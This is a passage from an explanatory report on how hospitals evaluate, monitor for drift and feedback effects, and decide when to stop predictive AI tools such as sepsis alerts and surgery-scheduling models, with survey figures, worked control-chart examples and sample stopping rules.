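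Hospitals also need evidence that only suppliers have. CHAI's *Cross-Cutting Work Groups* describes a draft list of what suppliers should provide, including evidence on clinical safety, fairness, reliability and monitoring. CHAI plans to test the list with pairs of suppliers and health systems, measuring how much work the list requires and whether several hospitals can reuse the same evidence.

Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, note that the Joint Commission had not made its guidance a condition of accreditation. They expect courts to consider the guidance when deciding whether a hospital took reasonable care. They also think doctors could cite it to argue that the hospital was responsible for checking the tool. Hospitals that cannot afford to comply would be in a difficult position, although courts may take their resources into account.

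### What hospitals report doing

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI report evaluating at least some of their models on their own data, but far fewer report doing so for all or most of them. The table gives the 2024 figures from Chang and colleagues.

| Hospitals using predictive AI | Evaluated accuracy | Evaluated bias | Evaluated after rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a few models | 82% | 74% | 79% |
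| All or most models | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| All or most, independent hospitals | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| All or most, hospitals in a larger system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| All or most, fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| All or most, 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |

Few hospitals said they did no evaluation. Only about 3% had evaluated none of their models for accuracy, while 15% answered "don't know". That answer rose to 21% for bias and was 18% for evaluation after rollout. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, usually the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has checked the models for bias, the hospital probably has no approval file, or has one that the people running the software have never seen.

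These are hospitals' own reports, and nobody audited them. Only 51% of hospitals responded, and although the analysts weighted the results to represent all hospitals, they could not correct for every difference between those that answered and those that didn't. According to MedTech Dive, researchers warned in an earlier analysis that enthusiasm about AI and worries about bias may lead hospitals to overstate how much they evaluate. The survey question also didn't define a good evaluation, so a hospital that calculated one AUROC could give the same answer as one that ran a three-month silent trial.

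In that analysis of the 2023 survey, Paige Nong and colleagues found that hospitals using models to predict inpatients' risks were more likely to report evaluating them locally than hospitals using models for billing or outpatient follow-up. The researchers suggested that this "may reflect a misperception that administrative applications of AI are lower risk", as quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

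The finding is only indirect evidence about scheduling. The published accounts mention billing and outpatient follow-up but not scheduling. Hospitals were asked what share of their models they had evaluated, but not which ones, so a hospital that answered "most" could have checked every sepsis alert and no scheduling model. Asking about each type of tool separately would be more useful.

News reports also made the 2023 results look worse than they were. AHCJ and others reported that only 44% of hospitals had checked their models for bias. That figure appears to count only hospitals that checked all or most of their models, because Chang and colleagues give 44% for that group in 2023 and 73% for hospitals that checked at least a few.

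### Which hospitals can do the checks

Nong told AHCJ that the researchers wanted to see whether the divide between well-resourced and poorly resourced hospitals was growing. It grew between independent hospitals and those in larger systems. In 2023, 66% of hospitals in larger systems had evaluated the accuracy of all or most of their models, compared with 44% of independent ones. By 2024 the figures were 76% and 41%, so the gap grew from 22 percentage points to 35. The fall among independent hospitals could be due to chance, because few of them use predictive AI, but they showed no sign of catching up. The gap in evaluating models for bias also grew, from 16 points to 31.

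However, independent hospitals are much less likely to use predictive AI. Combining the two sets of figures, about 22% of independent hospitals and about 21% of hospitals in larger systems use it but haven't evaluated the accuracy of most of their models, or don't know whether they have. Poor evaluation is therefore a problem in larger systems too. A system can also evaluate a model once and share the result among its hospitals, which may explain some of their high scores but doesn't prove that the model works at each site.

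Nong and colleagues suggest several reasons why hospitals skip evaluation, including its cost, a lack of technical skill, and the belief that nobody requires it. Palmieri and colleagues question whether thousands of hospitals should each do this work. They point out that a hospital can rely on a state licence instead of retesting every doctor's competence from scratch, but no agency provides an equivalent for AI. CHAI proposed a network of private laboratories to vet algorithms. The Trump administration opposes the idea, and critics worry that a coalition with so many industry members could entrench the largest suppliers.

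A shared laboratory could test a model on a large and varied set of patients, including groups too small to study at one hospital. Each hospital would still have to check things the laboratory could not, such as whether its data feed fails at night and whether its coordinator has time for a noon review.

Software may reduce the local work. According to UC San Diego's *Epic plans to launch AI validation software for healthcare organizations*, Epic has developed a suite that collects and maps the data needed to evaluate models, work that an Epic executive calls the most time-consuming part of validation. The hospital would still have to define the event and choose the prediction window and alert threshold.

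A small hospital can check a case-length model without this help. If the model's errors vary as much as Pennsylvania's, 300 operations are enough to estimate its mean absolute error to within about five minutes, and the hospital can calculate it in a spreadsheet of predicted and actual times. Checking a sepsis alert is much harder. A hospital with 200 admissions a month, 2% of them with sepsis, would need almost two years to collect the 92 cases required for a rough estimate of the alert's sensitivity. It would do better to pool its results with similar hospitals and keep its existing warning score running until they have enough cases.

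## Monitoring a live tool and deciding when to stop it

An approval file describes how a tool performed in the past, but a hospital's patients, staff, records and software keep changing. Drift is a change in any of these that makes a model less accurate over time. Tools can also fail suddenly, when a data feed stops or an update changes what a field means. The monitoring plan should cover both kinds of failure. It should also account for staff acting on the tool's predictions, which changes the data that the hospital later uses to judge those predictions.

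### Causes of failure after rollout

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) groups the causes of dataset shift into changes in technology, in patients and setting, and in behaviour. When a hospital adopts new diagnosis codes, a model may still rely on codes that staff no longer enter. A routine EHR update can redefine a field without the people who run the model being told. The mix of patients changes when an urban hospital takes over rural practices. Payment rules also affect the data. Recorded diagnoses of sepsis rose when sepsis was reimbursed at a higher rate than other causes of death.

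When a model predicts how long operations will take, a changed procedure code can be hard to spot. If the hospital renumbers a common procedure, the model finds no past cases under the new code and uses a rule-of-thumb time instead. The resulting booking looks like any other, so staff should track the share of operations without enough history. If that share jumps from 22% to 30% in one week, a changed code is a more likely cause than a sudden run of rare operations.

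Partial failures are often harder to notice than complete ones. If the laboratory feed stops, a deterioration model may treat the missing results as tests that nobody ordered. Its scores then fall, the alerts stop, and busy ward staff have no reason to complain. If a tool normally raises 20 alerts a day, spread evenly, eight hours without one should happen by chance only about once in 800 such periods. The software should report a long gap in alerts as a fault.

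### The surge in sepsis alerts in spring 2020

The best-documented failure of this kind involves the first Epic Sepsis Model, which already had an AUROC of only 0.63 at the University of Michigan. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts before and after COVID-19 arrived. Three weeks before the first case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients a day and 953 alerts. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts, so the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

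Part of the rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If the hospitals had only lost 3,525 patients who never triggered alerts, the same 953 alerts a day would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. The additional 410 alerts a day must reflect a change in who was in hospital or how ill they were.

It is less clear how many of the alerts were false. Finlayson and colleagues call them spurious and say the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and note that even correct alerts can be disruptive when staff are short. An alert could also identify a dangerously ill patient but prompt the wrong treatment, because many sepsis protocols assume a bacterial infection.

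Michigan's committee for clinical AI switched the alerts off in April 2020, between three and four weeks after the hospital's first COVID-19 admission. Nurses had reported too many alerts. The decision was reasonable even without proof that the model had become less accurate, because alerts that nurses can't act on do little good. Neither publication reports whether patients did better or worse without the alerts.

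### How quickly models drift

Slow drift may not show up in the measure that hospitals most often check. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on emergency visits to a hospital in Perth, Australia, from 2016 and 2017, and tested it on each quarter from 2018 to 2023. Its AUROC averaged 0.875, slightly better than in training. But its forecast of daily admissions was off by an average of 7.4 beds, at a hospital that admitted about 62 emergency patients a day. The AUROC did not reflect this error because it does not measure whether the probabilities are too high or too low.

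Retraining every three or six months cut the bed error to between 4.0 and 4.5, with no reliable difference between the two schedules. The error still grew over the six years. Each retraining used all the earlier data, so recent changes carried little weight.

Hospitals can check a model's inputs before they know any outcomes. The population stability index compares an input's current distribution with its distribution in the training data. For each category, subtract the old share from the new one, multiply by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old, and add up the results. If the share of patients who arrive by ambulance rises from 20% to 40%, the index is:

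0.2 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.2) − 0.2 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.8) = 0.20

Williams and colleagues treat index values from 0.1 to 0.25 as moderate instability and higher values as serious. The index for the patient's main complaint was above 0.25 in all but one quarter, including most of 2018, when the bed forecasts were still good. A high index is therefore a reason to check the predictions rather than to stop the tool.

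Some models drift little. Jiao and Kannampallil found no measurable decline over ten months in their model of surgery in progress, although the period included the yearly change of trainees. A second model trained on newer data had an error of 27.4 minutes, compared with 27.6 for the first. Jiao and Kannampallil suggest that retraining once a year is probably enough. But their model relies heavily on signs that an operation is ending, which change little from year to year, whereas a booking model relies on surgeons' past times. Their model also ran silently, so staff could not respond to its predictions.

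Other evidence suggests that a year may be too long. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* describes a study that followed four models across 1.83 million records, in which the decline was most noticeable at one year. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* argues that academic medicine has no systematic science of retraining. For now, a hospital has to use its own monitoring results to choose the interval.

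Retraining can also help patients unequally. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) tracked models predicting death, readmission and pneumonia after 1.7 million operations on US veterans. They updated the models whenever calibration worsened for patients as a whole. Gaps in accuracy between Black and White patients, and between women and men, changed over time. The updates narrowed some gaps and widened others, so a hospital should compare the model's accuracy for each group before and after every update.

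### How a longer slot can lengthen an operation

Scheduling predictions can change the times they predict. Jin, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Server Behavior to Schedule Deviations and Its Consequences*, studied 7,868 operations at a Canadian children's hospital. When an operation started 23 minutes late, the surgical team finished it about 5.6% faster than usual. When it started 16 minutes early, the team took about 10.5% longer. Cleaning teams reacted the same way, but more strongly.

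This is indirect evidence about slot length, because the study measured how teams respond to being early or late. But generous slots make early starts more common. If teams then slow down, their recorded operating times will be longer, and a model retrained on those times will recommend longer slots.

Take a 120-minute operation that the hospital books with a 13-minute margin, and suppose that the team uses up 30% of any spare time. The operation takes 124 minutes. After retraining, the model predicts 124, the hospital books 137, and the operation takes 125. It eventually settles at just under 126. In general, if the margin is m and teams use up a share k of the spare time:

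extra length = m × k ÷ (1 − k)

If teams used up 80% of the spare time, the operation's length would settle at 172 minutes. The model's measured error would stay low throughout, because each operation would take about as long as predicted.

The number of cases booked into a room may also affect how long each one takes. Wang, Cabrera and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical and Nonclinical Effects on Operative Duration*, analysed 2,451 chest operations at a Chinese hospital. Operations were about 8 minutes shorter for each extra case in the room that day, up to four, and about 12 minutes longer for each case after that. Because the analysis sorted operations into only 11 types, the pattern may simply reflect schedulers putting quicker operations together.

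A hospital can test for feedback directly. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes setting aside some cases at regular intervals to check whether predictions are changing outcomes. For routine operations, a hospital could randomly add either no margin or 15 minutes for a month, then compare the actual times.

The hospital should be more careful about testing shorter slots. Jin and colleagues found that operations that ran faster than scheduled led to more readmissions and repeat operations. They used late starts to separate the effect of speed from the effect of case difficulty. This method assumes that a late start harms patients only by making the team hurry, but staff tiredness could also contribute. The possible harm is still serious enough to rule out shortening slots just to improve a room's figures.

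### When a successful warning looks wrong

A deterioration alert is meant to help staff prevent the event it predicts. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 30% risk of deteriorating without treatment, and staff who receive the alerts prevent a third of the cases. Then 20 patients deteriorate instead of 30, and the model seems to overestimate risk by half.

Retraining on these records could undo the benefit. The new model gives similar patients a risk of 20%. If the alert threshold is 25%, they no longer trigger an alert, and 30 of them deteriorate again. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) warns that the models that lead to the most effective treatment may appear the least accurate after rollout. The paper recommends measuring how often clinicians follow the model's advice, because if they follow it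 often, the apparent errors are more likely to be deteriorations that treatment prevented.

Vaid and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, simulated these effects with 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often clinicians acted on predictions and how well the treatment worked.

| Simulated situation | Effect |
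|---|---|
| Retraining a model of death once, after clinicians had used it | Specificity fell by 9% to 39% |
| Building a model of death after clinicians had used a model of kidney injury | Specificity fell by 8% to 15% |
| Using both models at the same time | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

The specificity figures are for models set to catch 90% of deaths. The ranges are wide because they depend on assumptions about clinicians and treatment, and a hospital rarely knows in advance which assumptions hold. The second result means a hospital can't avoid the problem by checking each tool separately.

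Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* advises health systems to record which patients' care a prediction has influenced. Developers could then adjust for those patients or leave them out of the training data, though leaving them out creates its own bias because they are mostly the patients at highest risk. Scotland's emergency admission score has the same difficulty. According to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, family doctors could already see and act on the previous version's scores when developers prepared the new one.

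### When a harmful prediction looks right

A prediction can also make itself come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of radiotherapy for patients near the end of life. A hospital wants to treat fewer people and uses a model to select those likely to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital no longer treats them, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

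With invented figures for 100 patients of each type, the results might be:

| Policy | Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | Model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 40% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 20% | 60% | 0.71 |

If twenty more patients died within six months but the model's AUROC improved, a committee that monitored only AUROC would conclude that the rollout had gone well.

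A calibration check would at least show that something had changed, since the model predicted 40% survival for the first group and only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model stays perfectly calibrated after it starts guiding treatment, it has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where the treatment made no difference. Stable calibration is therefore not good evidence that a tool meant to prevent harm is working. The proof covers a simple case, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one.

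Retraining can make this kind of harm worse. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that gives a transplant patient a 9% chance of survival, just below a hospital's 10% cut-off for a machine that adds oxygen to the blood. The hospital stops offering the machine to such patients, they die, and the model, retrained on those deaths, puts their chance of survival at zero. Something milder could happen in a clinic if patients with a high no-show risk get overbooked slots, wait longer and stop coming.

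A hospital should therefore track treatments and outcomes as well as accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to the model. If a hospital has already rolled out a tool, a regression discontinuity design around the alert threshold is more practical. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this method to models and thresholds that change over time. The method works only if staff can't systematically alter a patient's inputs to move the score across the threshold.

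### A control chart for prediction errors

A control chart plots a measure over time and marks the range that chance would normally explain. Suppose a model's usual mean absolute error is 40 minutes, and the individual absolute errors have a standard deviation of 45 minutes. The average error over n cases then has a standard deviation of 45 ÷ √n minutes. The usual limit, called a three-sigma limit, is three of these standard deviations above the 40-minute baseline.

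With 200 cases a week, the limit is 40 + 3 × 45 ÷ √200, or about 49.5 minutes. For a service with 10 cases a week, it is 40 + 3 × 45 ÷ √10, or about 83 minutes.

A local failure can go unnoticed within these two limits. If a new surgical robot raises one small service's error from 40 to 60 minutes, the hospital's average rises by only 1 minute. The service's own chart would signal in about 6% of weeks, so the first signal would take about 18 weeks on average.

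A cumulative chart detects such a change sooner. Each week, it adds the service's average error minus 50 (halfway between 40 and 60) to a running total that can't go below zero. It raises an alarm when the total passes 57, which is four standard deviations of the weekly average.

| Week | Average error (minutes) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 12 |
| 2 | 48 | 10 |
| 3 | 71 | 31 |
| 4 | 66 | 47 |
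| 5 | 58 | 55 |
| 6 | 64 | 69 |

No single week came near 83 minutes, but the total triggered an alarm in week six, which is about the average delay for a change of this size. If the weekly averages follow a bell curve, this chart also gives fewer false alarms than the three-sigma chart. Real errors include a few very large ones, so a small service should test its limits on past data first.

Tighter limits catch problems earlier but waste more staff time on false alarms. With 20 services, three-sigma charts would give between one and two false alarms a year. Two-sigma charts would give about 24, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

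The hospital also needs a chart of the average signed error, to catch steady underestimates. With these figures, the limit for 200 cases is about 13 minutes in either direction. A steady 10-minute underestimate would cross it in roughly one week in four.

The same method works for alert burden. If 9% of a hospital's 400 inpatients trigger an alert on a normal day, the three-sigma limit is about 13%. In the 24-hospital study, the average share reached 15% in the third week after the first COVID-19 case. A chart like this might have shown the problem about a week before Michigan switched off its model. Patients often trigger alerts on several days in a row, so the limit should be based on the hospital's own day-to-day variation.

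### What else to track

Schedulers may hear about a new technique or a slow new surgeon before the error charts show a problem, so their overrides can give an early warning. The hospital should count overrides by service. If one service suddenly lengthens half its bookings, someone should ask why. A fall to almost no overrides also needs explaining, because the model may have improved or staff may have stopped checking it.

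For alerts, the hospital should track how many each nurse gets per shift, how many there are for each true case, and how many go unanswered. For scheduling, it should track same-day cancellations, overtime and how long patients fast. It should also break down waits and cancellations by patient group. A group that makes up 5% of 200 weekly cases has only 10 a week, so the hospital should track its results cumulatively, as it would for a small service.

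Workarounds are harder to count. A surgeon who wants a longer slot might add a second procedure to the booking and then not do it. The slot is long enough for that patient, but the model learns to predict too short a time for the combined operation. A monthly comparison of booked and performed procedures would reveal this. Handwritten lists beside the screen are another sign of workarounds, but someone has to visit the office to see them.

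### Rules for stopping

A hospital should write its stopping rules before rollout, when nobody has to defend a failing project. The following rules are for a hypothetical hospital that performs 200 operations a week.

| What happens | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| The tool may have contributed to a death or serious injury | Stops it the same day |
| Predictions are more than 12 hours old | Has the software hide them and show past averages |
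| The weekly error exceeds 49.5 minutes | Looks for the cause within two working days, and stops the tool if past averages are now more accurate |
| A small service's running total passes 57 | Returns that service to past averages |
| Alerts exceed what nurses can assess for three shifts in a row | Pauses the least urgent alerts and reviews the threshold |
| Cancellations in one patient group double over three months | Reviews how the tool orders that group's operations |

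The third rule compares the model with the fallback because a bad month can affect both. If the model's error rises to 52 minutes while past averages are off by 60, switching to the averages would make the schedule worse. If the averages are off by only 50, the hospital should stop using the model despite the small difference, because it is paying for a tool that no longer helps.

Stopping an alert is a harder decision because some patients may lose their only early warning. The hospital should keep NEWS2 or another simple score running alongside the model so that the ward still has a warning system if the alert is stopped.

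The owner of a scheduling tool should stop it if they reasonably suspect it is faulty, since a needless stop usually means only a few days of less accurate bookings. Switching the model off leaves its old predictions in the calendar. A hospital that books four weeks ahead could have 800 operations scheduled with faulty estimates, and someone has to recheck those estimates, starting with the longest lists.

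### Working without the tool

The fallback must not depend on the system that failed. For operating rooms, a daily copy of average times by procedure and surgeon is enough to build an operating schedule, as long as it is stored outside the prediction software. Bed managers need a recent list of patients, isolation needs and empty beds. Both should be available on paper in case the EHR goes down.

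Manual work also takes staff time. If a scheduler needs three minutes to look up and adjust each estimate, 40 operations take two hours. A hospital that cut its scheduling staff after buying the tool may no longer have anyone free to do this, so the fallback plan should name who will do the work.

A team can lose the skill of scheduling without predictions as its members change. If a fifth of the schedulers leave each year, about half the team after three years will have joined since the rollout and may never have built a list without predictions. Practising without them for a day every few months gives these schedulers experience. The hospital can also compare their estimates with the actual times to check whether the fallback is still as accurate as the hospital assumed when it set the stopping rules.

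### Reporting incidents

Reporting systems are likely to miss harm from scheduling and bed tools. US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused, but a scheduling model is usually not a device. Staff may record a cancelled operation as "list overran" on the hospital's own incident form, which may have no place to mention the prediction. The patient doesn't know that a model set the slot, and the surgeon may not either. The harm is also spread across patients, with one fasting an extra three hours and another waiting a week for a new date. A lack of published incidents would therefore be weak evidence that these tools are safe.

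Staff need an easy way to report a suspicious output. Finlayson and colleagues add that staff should be told that someone has noted their concern and what, if anything, has changed. The report form can be short if the software automatically saves the model version, the inputs, the prediction, the decision rule, any override and the time of each step. Without that record, an investigator can't tell whether the prediction was wrong or whether it was sound and the problem lay in the decision rule or in how staff responded.

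The hospital should also look for incidents that nobody reports. Each month, a reviewer can check the original predictions for every same-day cancellation and every list that finished more than an hour late. For deterioration tools, the reviewer should start with cardiac arrests and unplanned intensive care transfers, including those with no alert. The hospital should report serious cases to the supplier too, because other hospitals may have the same version.

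### Restarting

Before restarting the tool, the hospital should know why it failed and show that the repair works. If the cause was a changed code, staff can correct the code and rerun the affected cases. If patients or practice have changed, the model may need retraining, and the team must decide how much old data to keep. Keeping all of it can obscure the recent change, as it may have done in Perth, but the past month alone would include few examples of rare operations.

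Rebuilding the software can introduce errors. Developers in Scotland had to recreate their admission model in a different computing environment. They first checked that the processed data matched the original exactly, then retrained the model and compared its AUROC and calibration with the earlier results. A hospital can run the same checks after a major EHR update.

The repaired tool should then run silently on current patients until there are enough cases to judge it. For a service with 10 operations a week, four weeks of cases measures the average error to within about 14 minutes either way, just enough to distinguish a return to 40 minutes from a continuing error of 60. The other services don't have to wait for this one if their own results are good. The person who approves the restart should see the results for each service and patient group, and staff should hear what went wrong before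 the predictions reappear on their screens.
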